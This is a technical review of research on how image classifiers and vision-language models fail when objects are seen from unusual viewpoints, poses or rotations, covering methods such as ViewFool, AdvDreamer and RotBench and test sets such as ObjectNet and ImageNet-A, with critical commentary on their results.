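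In the published examples, the classifier labelled the bus a "harmonica" and the pineapple a "plate". The bus and the planes were presumably toys, since they stood on paper. Successive frames of a video are nearly identical, so the 800 frames amount to only eight tests. The group also gave no error rate for videos from ordinary positions. Still, seven of the eight viewpoints misled the classifier when filmed with a real camera, even though nobody could place it exactly. The group also found misleading viewpoints for a chair, another keyboard, a street sign and a traffic light in their normal surroundings.

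### ImageNet-V

Running an 11-hour procedure for every object and every new classifier is impractical, so Dong's group published ImageNet-V, a fixed set of 10,000 pictures. It has 100 pictures of each of the 100 synthetic objects, drawn from the distributions that mislead ResNet-50. The background is always white.

Of 40 classifiers tested, most were right on 70% to 80% of pictures from ordinary viewpoints, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. The best, at 49.85%, was a large vision transformer that had first learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same design. Training against pixel noise didn't help, and neither did two popular ways of distorting training pictures. The viewpoints in ImageNet-V came from a search against ResNet-50, so a new search against another model could find viewpoints where that model does even worse.

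Vision-language models have since passed 50% accuracy. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports 60.3% for the largest CLIP model it tested and 77.3% for MetaCLIP, a version trained on 2.5 billion captioned pictures. The 2024 test may have used a different list of labels from the 2022 test, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Training against the worst viewpoints

The natural remedy is to find the worst cases and train on them, which also worked best for flat rotations. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a search like ViewFool's to find distributions of viewpoints that maximise the classifier's loss, and trains the classifier to minimise its loss on them.

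ViewFool was unsuitable for this because it fits only one bell curve. When Ruan's group plotted ResNet-50's loss against two camera angles, they saw several separate regions of failure. A classifier trained on one region may still fail in the others. The group's search, GMVFool, fits a weighted mixture of up to 15 bell curves. It took three minutes per object, while ViewFool took eight hours on the same kind of graphics card. Most of the speedup probably comes from a much faster type of NeRF, because fitting 15 curves is no less work than fitting one.

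Training starts from an ordinary classifier and runs as follows:

1. The program searches for the bad viewpoints of every training object.
2. In each later round, it repeats a shorter search for some of the objects. The earlier conference paper, *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), specifies one randomly chosen object per category.
3. It draws new pictures of the objects from their bad viewpoints. Some of the time it borrows the distribution of another object in the same category, since different sofas, for instance, mislead the classifier from similar angles. This keeps the training pictures varied.
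4. It mixes these pictures with ordinary ImageNet photographs, at a ratio of 1 to 32, and adjusts the classifier's weights.

The group built 1,000 synthetic objects, ten in each of 100 ImageNet categories. They trained on nine objects per category and tested on the tenth. The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from these categories and on the new objects at the worst viewpoints that GMVFool found.

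| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, worst viewpoints | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, worst viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Plus usual views of the objects | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| Plus random views | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| Plus worst views, one bell curve | 85.66% | 58.75% | 92.70% | 82.03% |
| Plus worst views, mixture | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

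Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed, and the classifiers did much better on objects outside the training set. Alcorn's group had seen almost no improvement on new objects, but they had trained on only one object per category. Most of the gain here came from training on bad viewpoints of any kind. Using the mixture instead of a single bell curve added only about a point, or three to five points when the group tested with ViewFool's search.

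The gains were far smaller on photographs of real objects. Ruan's group tested ResNet-50 on frames from videos of five kinds of object. Accuracy rose from 81.42% to 86.93% for cameras and from 60.19% to 63.40% for computers, but by less than one percentage point for shoes and chairs. It rose from 35.92% to 37.39% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions. These pictures don't come from a search for the worst viewpoint, so they cause fewer of the errors that training against the worst case corrects. The synthetic training objects probably also look too different from real ones for the full benefit to carry over.

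The group also published ImageNet-V+, a set of about 100,000 pictures from viewpoints that GMVFool found for ViT-B/16. The new training raised that model's accuracy on the set from 11.80% to 75.49%. But the pictures show the same 1,000 objects, nine-tenths of which the group had used for training, and the group doesn't mention removing those, so the held-out results in the table are safer evidence. Vision-language models that hadn't had this training did worse on ImageNet-V+ than on pictures of the same objects from a range of viewpoints. The largest CLIP scored 48.49%, compared with 76.16% on the other pictures, and BLIP-2 scored 57.92%, compared with 83.76%.

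### A certificate for viewpoints

A certificate for viewpoints requires a 3D model of the object, which a NeRF can supply. Ruan's group adapted the voting proof that Fischer's team had used for rotation, replacing the rotated copies with views that the NeRF draws from random nearby viewpoints. If the runner-up gets every vote that the leading label doesn't, the formula for the radius simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁), where p₁ is again the leading label's share. Because the NeRF draws every view afresh, this proof avoids the error from blending pixels twice, which complicated the proof for flat pictures.

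The radius covers all six viewpoint numbers together, each measured against half its allowed range. If only one angle changes, a radius of 0.1 allows 18 degrees in the angle that can go all the way round, and 7 and 3 degrees in the other two. With σ = 0.1 and p₁ = 0.9, for example, the radius is 0.1 × 1.28 = 0.128, which allows about 23 degrees of movement round the object if nothing else changes.

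From a typical viewpoint, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an average radius of 0.105 and a certified accuracy of 41%. Training against the worst viewpoints raised these to 0.150 and 77%. For ViT-B/16, the same training raised the radius from 0.167 to 0.201 and certified accuracy from 78% to 94%. Each proof uses 1,000 sampled viewpoints and holds with 99.9% confidence.

This certificate requires a NeRF of the object in front of the camera to vote over viewpoints, while the one for rotation only requires rotating the photograph. A car doesn't have a NeRF of an unfamiliar vehicle, so researchers can use the method to compare classifiers on known objects, but a camera system couldn't run it in use.

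### Tuning vision-language models

Ruan's group estimated in 2024 that training ResNet-50 on 1,000 objects with their earlier method took about 400 hours on a graphics card, and the same method would take too long for large vision-language models. Omniview-Tuning skips the search for camera positions that cause failures. It uses 4.6 million existing pictures of about 95,000 objects, some synthetic and some taken from videos of real objects. Another model wrote the captions, but it misnamed objects seen from unusual angles, so the group gave it the correct category each time.

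For each object, the program averages the representations of all its views, giving more weight to typical ones, and picks the five views furthest from that average. It then adds a term to the usual training loss:

matching loss + λ · Σ max(distance from average + m, 0)

The matching loss falls when the model pairs pictures with their captions. The sum runs over the five outlying views of each object, and m is a fixed margin. Training therefore pulls the outliers towards the average and leaves the other views alone, which is meant to preserve the model's existing abilities. To save computation, the group trained only small added components, which made up 11.8 million of the 428 million parameters in the largest models.

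| Accuracy before and after tuning | OpenCLIP, large | MetaCLIP, large |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.2% → 77.3% | 79.1% → 77.7% |
| ImageNet-V | 65.7% → 72.2% | 77.3% → 79.3% |
| ImageNet-V+ | 53.2% → 69.8% | 66.4% → 75.4% |
| OOD-CV, real objects in unusual poses | 52.4% → 57.3% | 58.9% → 57.0% |
| MIRO, objects seen from all round | 42.3% → 50.0% | 48.1% → 46.4% |

OpenCLIP improved on all five sets of pictures. MetaCLIP, which was better to begin with, improved only on the two synthetic sets and got slightly worse on the other three. Both models gained most on ImageNet-V+, which the group had made from a collection of objects that was also in the tuning data. The evidence that the tuning helps a strong model with unfamiliar objects is therefore weak. A similar pattern appeared when the group put a tuned CLIP inside LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words. By the strictest measure,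 the tuned CLIP raised the larger LLaVA's accuracy from 21.2% to 26.4% on ImageNet-V+, but lowered it from 48.6% to 48.2% on photographs of real objects in unusual poses.

Later vision encoders still lose accuracy when the camera moves. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tests them on marking out objects from unseen viewpoints rather than classifying them. The DINO models, including DINOv3, did better than models trained with captions, but they lost accuracy too.

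Training on many viewpoints is also used for robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. These models tend to depend on the camera's position during training. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which changes to the camera cut their success rate from over 90% to below 30%. *G³VLA* (2026) describes a model that receives geometric information and learns from simulated demonstrations re-rendered from 16 viewpoints. It beat its baseline at all eight viewpoints held back for testing. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) reports training with five real camera placements and testing with repositioned and handheld cameras. According to *InfiNoVA* (2026), that approach still struggles with large changes of viewpoint. InfiNoVA leaves the robot's model unchanged and adds new views of the existing demonstrations to the training data, which is similar to Ruan's method but without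 the search for the worst case.

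## Changing an object's pose in a single photograph to mislead vision-language models

ViewFool needs about 100 pictures of an object before it can search for misleading viewpoints, but a tester often has only one. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvDreamer, a method that works from a single photograph. It turns the object within its scene and searches for poses in which a vision-language model names it wrongly. Because a photograph shows only one side of an object, software has to invent the rest, so a wrong answer may come from the new pose or from flaws in the invented picture.

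### From one photograph to a new pose

To change the pose of a fire truck in a street photograph, one program finds the truck and cuts it out, and an image generator fills the hole with more street. Another program, TripoSR, builds a 3D model of the truck from the cut-out. It fills in the hidden sides based on what it has learned from other objects, so the far side of this truck is a guess.

AdvDreamer then draws the 3D model in a new pose, described by three angles, a sideways shift, a vertical shift and a scale. According to the supplement to the conference version, *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2025), the first angle can take any value, the second covers a range of 40 degrees and the third a range of 20. The truck can be scaled from half to one and a half times its size. If the angles are yaw, pitch and roll, in the order the paper lists them, the truck can face any direction but never tips far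 over. These poses are much closer to everyday ones than Alcorn's, in which a bus could hang upside down.

Finally, a second image generator puts the turned truck back into the street and adds matching shadows.

### Scoring the picture

Each new picture receives a score for how badly it misleads the model and another for how natural it looks.

The first score is based on how OpenCLIP labels objects. OpenCLIP computes one representation for the picture and one for each of many captions, such as "a photo of a fire truck". It rates the similarity between the picture's representation and each caption's from −1 to 1, and takes the label from the most similar caption. AdvDreamer converts these similarities into probabilities and a loss, just as it would a classifier's scores.

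Suppose there are three labels, with similarities of 0.30 for "fire truck", 0.25 for "train" and 0.20 for "mug". The probability of "fire truck" is 35.0% and the loss is 1.05. If turning the truck changes the first two similarities to 0.22 and 0.28, the model's answer becomes "train", but the loss rises only to 1.11. Such small differences are enough to guide the search because it uses only the order of the losses.

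The naturalness score comes from a small network on top of DINOv2. It rates each picture from 0 to 4 for visual realism and separately for physical plausibility, so a truck hovering above the road should get a low plausibility rating. The network was trained on GPT-4o's ratings of roughly 100,000 pictures, which volunteers corrected.

On 175 test pictures, the network's marks were within one point of people's marks 67.82% of the time. This is a modest result, since two marks drawn evenly at random from a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time. GPT-4o itself reached 64.94% and took about four minutes, while the network took five seconds.

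### Updating the search

To follow a gradient, the program would have to work backwards through the image generators, which is difficult and unreliable. AdvDreamer uses an evolution strategy instead, a type of search that draws random candidates, keeps the best and draws the next ones near them. Each round has four steps:

1. The program draws a batch of poses from a bell curve over the six pose numbers.
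2. It makes a picture for each pose and computes both scores.
3. It keeps the ten pictures with the highest loss, and of those the five that look most natural.
4. It moves the centre of the bell curve to the average of the five remaining poses and adjusts the curve's shape.

Suppose the bell curve is centred on a yaw of 90 degrees and the five remaining poses have yaws of 95, 110, 120, 130 and 145 degrees. If we ignore the tanh function that keeps values within their limits, the new centre is 120 degrees.

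The shape of the curve matters because pose numbers can mislead the model in combination. ViewFool set the spread of each number separately, while AdvDreamer also tracks how the numbers vary together. If the trucks that mislead the model tend to be both turned further and smaller, the next round draws more poses with both properties.

The search stops after 15 rounds, by which time the results have levelled off. It takes about 16.5 minutes per photograph on one graphics card, while ViewFool took about 11 hours per object. The formula printed in the paper would reward unnatural pictures, but this is presumably a sign error, because the pictures became more natural when the group added the scorer.

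### Results of the direct attacks

Ruan's group tested the method on 300 ImageNet photographs from 30 categories, running a separate search against each model.

| Accuracy | OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP, ViT-G/14 | BLIP-2, ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 98.0% | 96.4% | 81.0% |
| Random poses | 62.6% | 63.5% | 55.7% |
| Poses drawn from the found distribution | 54.0% | 53.5% | 49.1% |
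| Centre of the distribution | 18.0% | 18.7% | 15.7% |

The second and third rows average ten pictures per photograph, and the last row uses one. The larger OpenCLIP, with 2.5 billion parameters, did about as badly as the smaller one, with 149 million.

Poses sampled from AdvDreamer's distribution misled the smaller OpenCLIP only slightly more often than random poses did, but the pose at the distribution's centre misled it far more often. The gap between the centre and the sampled poses was much smaller for ViewFool, whose objective includes a term that rewards finding a broad range of viewpoints that cause failure. AdvDreamer has no such term, so the centre of its distribution may be a narrow weak spot that a real photographer would often miss.

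The group also attacked five openly available models that answer in sentences, targeting the part of each model that processes the picture. LLaVA-1.5 answered 68.6% of questions about the original photographs correctly, 56.3% after a random change of pose and 53.8% at the centre of the distribution, so random changes accounted for most of the drop. The larger LLaVA-1.6 scored 71.2%, 54.3% and 46.9%. Moving an object can also change the right answer to a question, such as which way a bus is facing, so some answers marked wrong may be correct for the new pose. When the models wrote captions, the centre poses lowered the quality scores GPT-4 gave them by 31% to 40%.

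### Was it the pose or the picture?

OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by 80 percentage points between the original photographs and the centre of the distribution. Random poses alone account for 35 of those points, but it's unclear how much of the drop is due to pose, because every random picture has also been through the cutting, rebuilding and pasting. A useful control would be to rebuild the truck and put it back in its original pose, since any errors would then come from the process itself, but the paper reports no such test.

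The search could make artefacts worse, because a badly distorted truck is hard to recognise and so has a high loss. When Ruan's group ran the search without the naturalness scorer, OpenCLIP's accuracy over the found distribution was 48.6%, compared with 54.0% with the scorer. GPT-4o's average marks for the pictures were also lower without the scorer, at 1.60 instead of 2.52 for realism and 1.39 instead of 2.57 for plausibility. The scorer therefore removed some failures that depended on unnatural pictures. Others may remain, because the marks with the scorer were still only about 2.5 out of 4, and GPT-4o was not an independent judge, since the scorer had learned from its marks.

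A comparison in *AdvDreamer Unveils* includes real photographs of objects in unusual poses, from the OOD-CV and ObjectNet collections. They scored 3.0 to 3.3 for naturalness. They misled OpenCLIP 17.3% and 23.8% of the time, compared with 82.0% for AdvDreamer's pictures. GPT-4o was wrong on 2.0% of the OOD-CV photographs and none of the ObjectNet ones. Lower error rates are expected here, because nobody searched for the worst pose when taking these photographs. Still, they show that an unusual pose in a real photograph is usually not enough to mislead these models.

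The physical test is the best evidence that some of the failures come from pose. The group photographed 12 objects, including a laptop, a shoe, a fire truck and an airliner (the larger ones were presumably models). They ran AdvDreamer against OpenCLIP, then filmed the real objects in the poses it found, producing 3,807 frames. OpenCLIP classified all 12 objects correctly in the original photographs and none in the generated pictures. Its average accuracy on the video frames was 51.3%.

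That average hides large differences between objects:

| Object | Frames that OpenCLIP labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Water jug | 0.0% |
| Rubbish bin | 0.4% |
| Fire truck | 1.0% |
| Police van | 25.3% |
| Traffic light | 47.2% |
| Street sign | 48.2% |
| Airliner | 49.4% |
| Ambulance | 68.4% |
| Forklift | 85.0% |
| Tank | 90.9% |
| Laptop | 99.5% |
| Shoe | 100.0% |

The jug, the bin and the fire truck misled OpenCLIP in almost every frame, without any generated pictures. The shoe and the laptop hardly ever did, although their generated pictures had. Either artefacts in those pictures had misled the model, or the camera missed a narrow range of bad poses. The overall rate of 51.3% is close to OpenCLIP's 54.0% on pictures drawn from the found distributions. This would fit the second explanation, since a moving camera also samples poses around the centre. But the two tests used different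 objects, so the match could be a coincidence.

As with ViewFool's videos, the test amounts to one case per object, and the group reported no results for videos of the same objects in ordinary or random poses. The test shows that some real objects in these poses mislead OpenCLIP, but not that a search was needed to find such poses.

The search had targeted OpenCLIP, but the filmed objects also misled LLaVA-1.5. It chose the right name from a list in about a third of the frames, compared with 83.3% of the original photographs. Its wrong choices in the published examples include "kite" for the airliner and "train" for the fire truck.

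### MM3DTBench

Ruan and colleagues collected 215 of these difficult pictures, some generated and some photographed, in a benchmark called MM3DTBench. Each picture comes with an object's true name, its location in the scene and three wrong names. In one task, the model is given a question such as "What is the object on the right side of the table?" and chooses from the four names. In the other, it answers without being given options, and GPT-4 compares the answer with the true name without access to the picture.

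| Model | Four choices | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% | 46.5% |
| CogVLM | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| InternVL | 46.1% | 49.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.4% | 24.6% |
| Claude 3 | 35.8% | 24.2% |

The full comparison covers 13 models, and the weakest, LRV-Instruction, scored 23.7% with four choices, where guessing would score 25%.

A low score on MM3DTBench doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses when an object turns, because the group gives no scores for the same objects in their original poses. They also give no human score, so it isn't clear how many of the pictured objects people can name. The pictures are a selection of difficult cases, so the benchmark is better for ranking models than for estimating how often they fail in use. All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the ranking may not hold for their successors.

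### Misnaming an object and misjudging its rotation

Tests of newer models often measure how well the models judge rotation, as *Rotated, but How Far?* did, rather than whether they can name a rotated object. Readers can easily mistake low scores on these tests for failures to recognize objects.

Recognising a rotated object can conflict with judging how far the picture has turned. The defences against rotation train a classifier to give a photograph the same label at every angle, which rewards it for ignoring the angle. A model that ignored the angle completely would name rotated objects as accurately as upright ones, but it could estimate the rotation no better than chance.

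*Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 vision-language models on naming an object from 90 categories and on saying which of eight directions an arrow pointed in. When the pictures varied in rotation, GPT-4o named 29.8% of the objects and read 77.2% of the arrows correctly. The naming task seems to have been hard for reasons other than rotation, because GPT-4o scored only 31.5% when the objects varied in position and 31.9% when they varied in size.

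Fan's group also report a robustness score, which depends partly on how much accuracy varies across the changed pictures:

consistency = 1 − standard deviation of accuracy

By this formula, a model that is wrong every time counts as perfectly consistent. Phi-3 Vision, a small open model, got 1.8% of the objects right under rotation and scored 100 for robustness. The results table also lists identical accuracies in all eight columns for two unrelated models, InternVL-Mono and Llama 3.2 11B, which may be an error.

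### Which way up is the picture?

*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of whether models can judge rotation. It uses 350 photographs of people, everyday scenes and landscapes, and leaves out pictures that look much the same whichever way up they are, such as a tabletop seen from above. Each model saw every picture upright and turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees counter-clockwise, and had to choose which of the four angles applied. The pictures were square, so the models could not infer the rotation from their shape.

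The more expensive models took the test on a set of 50 pictures whose orientation is less obvious. Three people took the same test.

| Share of correct answers | Upright | 90° | Upside down | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
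| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

The people's scores are slightly inflated, because the group discarded any picture that at least two of the three people got wrong. This removed only two pictures, too few to explain a gap this large. With 50 pictures, chance can shift a score near 50% by about 7 points either way, so GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may be equally good at judging sideways pictures.

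All the models did well on upright pictures, partly because they tend to answer "upright". Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model from Alibaba, was correct on 95% of the upright pictures but only 3% of the upside-down ones, so it was almost certainly not judging the angle.

Sideways pictures were difficult even for the strongest models. A model that recognized a picture as sideways but guessed the direction at random would score 50% at both 90 and 270 degrees. The scores in the table are near that level, and GPT-4o does seem to have had trouble with direction. Niu's group gave it 600 sideways pictures and asked only whether each was turned clockwise or counter-clockwise. GPT-4o answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of the 300 counter-clockwise pictures and 259 of the 300 clockwise ones, so the true direction made almost no difference to its answer.

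Random guessing explains GPT-5's results less well. The model did considerably better when choosing between two directions than among four angles. Niu's group conclude that it often mistook sideways pictures for upright or upside-down ones.

A model can recognise what is in a scene and still misjudge its rotation, as GPT-4o did with a picture of buildings turned 90 degrees clockwise. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o used the buildings, sky and ground as clues but identified the turn as counter-clockwise. It also treated 90 degrees counter-clockwise and 270 degrees clockwise as different rotations, though they are the same. Some of the errors in RotBench may therefore come from faulty reasoning about angles rather than from poor vision.

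Other tests also suggest that naming objects is the easier task. In the two-name test by Ollikka's group, Gemini 1.5 Pro named objects in unusual poses almost as well as people did. *Spatial457* (2025) reports that vision-language models generally do worse as questions become more complex, particularly when the questions involve an object's 3D position and orientation.

### Attempts to improve the answers

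Niu and colleagues gave the models extra information about each picture, including a caption, a list of object positions and a map of distances from the camera, but none of it helped reliably. Asking the models to reason step by step improved some scores and lowered others. GPT-4.1's score rose from 63% to 88% at 90 degrees but fell from 19% to 3% at 270 degrees.

The stronger models did better when shown four copies of the picture at once, each turned a further 90 degrees. With instructions on how to use the copies, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 71% at 90 degrees and 74% at 270. o3 improved to 75% at 270 degrees but dropped to 31% at 90.

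Voting worked better for GPT-4o. The program again turns the picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, but asks about each version separately and subtracts the added turn from each answer. Suppose the picture arrives at 90 degrees and the model calls every sideways picture "90 degrees":

| Added turn | Actual angle | Model's answer | Answer minus added turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90° | 90° | 90° |
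| 90° | 180° | 180° | 90° |
| 180° | 270° | 90° | −90°, the same as 270° |
| 270° | 0° | 0° | −270°, the same as 90° |

Three of the four votes are for 90 degrees, the correct answer. The method works because two of the four versions are always upright or upside down, and the model usually recognises those orientations. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy at 270 degrees from 21% to 86%, and the model was at least 80% accurate at every angle. Qwen2.5-VL, which rarely recognised upside-down pictures, reached only 52% to 56%.

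Niu's group trained Qwen2.5-VL on 1,000 rotated photographs from another collection. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose to about 80%, but gains at 90 degrees kept coming with losses at 270 degrees, and vice versa. The group suggest that the model was alternating between two partial solutions during training, and that its vision encoder may not represent the direction of a turn clearly enough.

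Voting runs the model four times per picture and requires knowing in advance that the angle is one of four. A drone's camera can tilt by any amount, and checking a full circle in 10-degree steps would take 36 runs per picture.

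## Unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong

Ruan's group compared AdvDreamer's pictures with real photographs, some of which came from ObjectNet. ObjectNet's makers told people how to pose household objects but did not select pictures by whether a classifier failed on them. Researchers can use a collection like this to measure how often a classifier is wrong when nobody is trying to make it fail.

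### Objects posed to order

A classifier trained on web photographs can learn the shape of a chair along with photographers' habits, such as showing chairs upright and from the front. To remove these habits, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, had people photograph objects in their own homes and randomly chose the room, camera position and object rotation for each picture. They used four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom and washroom), three camera positions (from above, from the side and at 45 degrees) and 50 rotations.

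Contributors came from Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs. They read a short description of an object, with no picture, and confirmed that they owned one. Their phone then showed an animated box turning into the required position. Its faces were labelled with parts of the object, such as the front and top of a chair. They took the object to the assigned room, held it or propped it up to match the box, and photographed it. Most could match the rotation to within about 20 degrees. Nobody told them how cluttered the room should be, or asked them to vary the exposure or other camera settings.

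The group received 95,824 pictures from 5,982 people and kept 50,000, showing 313 kinds of object. Many of the rejected pictures were photographs of a screen, taken by people who didn't have the object.

Barbu's group tested six classifiers from 2012 to 2018 on the 113 kinds of object that also appear in ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet pictures of the same categories. The newer classifiers did better on both collections, but the gap didn't shrink. ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, labelled 29% of the pictures correctly. It recognised 60% to 80% of the plungers, drills and safety pins, but under 5% of the plates and pitchers.

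The group attributed most of the fall to the three conditions they had varied. For every category, they ranked the rooms by accuracy, then averaged the results at each rank across all categories. The gap between best and worst was 15 points for rooms, 15 for camera positions and 20 for rotations.

This method overstates the effects, because ranking produces a gap even when the condition makes no difference. Each category has about 164 pictures, or 41 per room. If ResNet-152 were right 29% of the time in every room, each room's score would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The best of four rooms would then beat the worst by nearly 15 points on average. For three camera positions, chance would produce a gap of about 10 points. The actual chance gaps are slightly smaller because some categories are much easier than others, but the breakdown is still weak evidence about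 rooms and only moderate evidence about camera positions.

The group also retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet pictures. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per category, and to 50% with 64. They took these small gains as a sign that the pictures are hard because of their varied conditions, not because of some quirk of the collection that a classifier could quickly learn. But retraining only the last layer limits what a network can learn, so retraining all of it might produce larger gains.

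### Cropping and wrong labels

A kitchen photograph labelled "banana" may also show a toaster, a mug and a plate. A classifier that outputs "toaster" is marked wrong, even though it has recognised an object in the picture. Borji (2020) argued in *ObjectNet Dataset* that this made the original test unfair. He drew a box round the labelled object in each of the 18,574 pictures from the 113 shared categories and gave classifiers only the contents of the box.

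In Borji's own tests, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. But his scores on the full pictures were lower than the published ones, possibly because he prepared the pictures differently, so part of the gain made up for that lower starting point. Compared with the published scores, cropping recovered 10 to 15 of the 40 to 45 points lost. Even if it had added 30 points to the published scores, a gap of at least 15 would have remained. Borji agreed that the classifiers did badly on ObjectNet, and he reached the same conclusion in a later version, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021).

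The remaining gap is hard to measure. Borji compared cropped ObjectNet pictures with uncropped ImageNet pictures, which favours ObjectNet. Cropping also reveals where the object is, and a robot in a kitchen wouldn't have that information.

While drawing the boxes, Borji found some wrong labels and some objects he thought people would find extremely hard to recognise, including a shovel and a tennis racket. Several categories also overlap, such as "bath towel" and "dishrag or hand towel". He didn't count these cases. Barbu's group ran a small trial in which they asked seven people which objects were in a scene, and the answers were right about 95% of the time. That suggests bad labels and unrecognisable objects account for around 5 points, far less than the whole fall in accuracy, although naming everything in a scene is easier than choosing the one label scored as correct.

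### Photographs selected because a classifier failed

ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, introduced, also consists of unedited photographs, but a classifier helped to choose them. The group picked 200 ImageNet categories that are hard to confuse with one another and downloaded photographs of them from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where users label their own pictures. They then filtered the photographs as follows:

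1. Two ResNet-50 classifiers labelled ten crops of each photograph. If either classifier got any crop right, or gave the true label a probability above 15%, the program deleted the photograph.
2. To keep the errors varied, the program allowed each particular confusion, such as a Persian cat with a lynx, at most 15 times.
3. Graduate students chose clear photographs that showed only one of the categories.

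The group started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. Filtering with the classifiers reduced these to 8,925, limiting repeated confusions reduced them to 1,452, and the students chose 80 of those. The complete set has 7,500 photographs, and the group estimated that people label about 90% of them correctly.

A small example shows what such a filter does to the scores. Suppose classifiers A and B each label 80 of 100 photographs correctly.

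| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 72 | 8 |
| A wrong | 8 | 12 |

If a tester keeps only the 20 photographs that A gets wrong, A necessarily scores 0% on them. B gets 8 of the 20 right, or 40%, so it looks far better, though the two were equally accurate on the original 100 photographs. If the tester had kept only the photographs that B gets wrong, the scores would be reversed.

B's 40% is still somewhat informative, because it depends on how much the two classifiers' errors overlap. If their errors were unrelated, B would be right on 80% of the photographs that A gets wrong, the same as on the rest. If they failed on exactly the same photographs, B would score zero, as A does.

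Other classifiers of the time scored close to zero on ImageNet-A. A new ResNet-50 that was not used in the filtering scored 2.17%, and DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored about 2%. Such classifiers usually get at least 90% of ordinary ImageNet pictures from these categories right. Separately trained networks therefore fail on the same photographs. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) notes that mainstream networks do even worse on ImageNet-A than on other robustness test sets, as expected after such filtering.

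Hendrycks's group tried several remedies. Training against pixel noise gave 1.68% accuracy, slightly worse than ordinary training. Training first on about ten times as many labelled pictures raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 11.41%. When they retrained a ResNet-50 on four-fifths of ImageNet-A, it still got less than 2% of the remaining fifth right, so the photographs share no simple feature that a network could learn to correct for. Changing the network's design helped more, and a vision transformer called DeiT-base reached 28.2%.

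The group didn't control pose as Barbu's team had, so pose is only one of many possible reasons for the failures. They saw classifiers rely on backgrounds, for example by labelling dumpsters as garbage trucks or associating snow with shovels. The label for a swimming alligator changed from frame to frame between unrelated things, including a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

### How later models score

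More recent models do far better on both collections. The table gives accuracy for encoders that, like OpenCLIP, choose the caption most similar to the picture and were not trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 67.5% | 50.6% | 27.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.7% | 74.9% | 72.4% |
| MoE-ViE-L/16 | 80.7% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| Seed-ViT | 83.6% | 79.2% | 85.5% |
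| Best competitor of Seed-ViT on the two harder sets | 83.8% | 82.2% | 87.3% |

The first three rows come from Meta's *MoE-ViE* paper (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), and the last two from ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). The MoE-ViE model uses only part of its network for each picture, which saves computation.

Zhang and colleagues trained the first three encoders on the same number of captioned pictures, 12.8 billion including repeats. The larger ViT also cuts pictures into finer patches. Its accuracy was 5 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, while the smaller ViT's was 17 points lower. A bigger network with finer patches can therefore remove most of this drop without more training pictures. The same change more than doubled accuracy on ImageNet-A.

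In the last row, the ObjectNet score is less than two points below the ImageNet score. The two scores cover different categories, so the small gap doesn't mean that unusual positions have almost stopped causing errors. ImageNet's labels include many similar breeds of dog, while the usual ObjectNet score leaves out many of the collection's 313 categories. *Perception Encoder* (2025) treats that reduced list as a source of bias and also tests its models on the full set. The table has no comparison over shared categories like the one that produced Barbu's 40 to 45 points.

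ObjectNet has also been online since 2019, so some of its pictures may be among the billions these encoders were trained on. Barbu's group anticipated this and added a one-pixel red border to every picture to make copies easier to detect.

Seed-ViT's score of 87.3% on ImageNet-A is close to the estimated 90% for people. ResNet-50's mistakes are therefore a poor guide to which photographs mislead a large encoder. To find the hardest photographs for Seed-ViT, someone would have to repeat the filtering with Seed-ViT, and its score on the new set would start near zero.

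### People who get only a glimpse

In their 2022 study of 38 networks, Abbas and Deny looked through the mistakes and judged which ones a person would avoid, without testing any human participants. Even the best network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, mistook a bicycle for a unicycle and a cannon at 90 degrees for a harp. Other errors seemed excusable, such as naming the wrong kind of shark when a hammerhead's head was out of sight.

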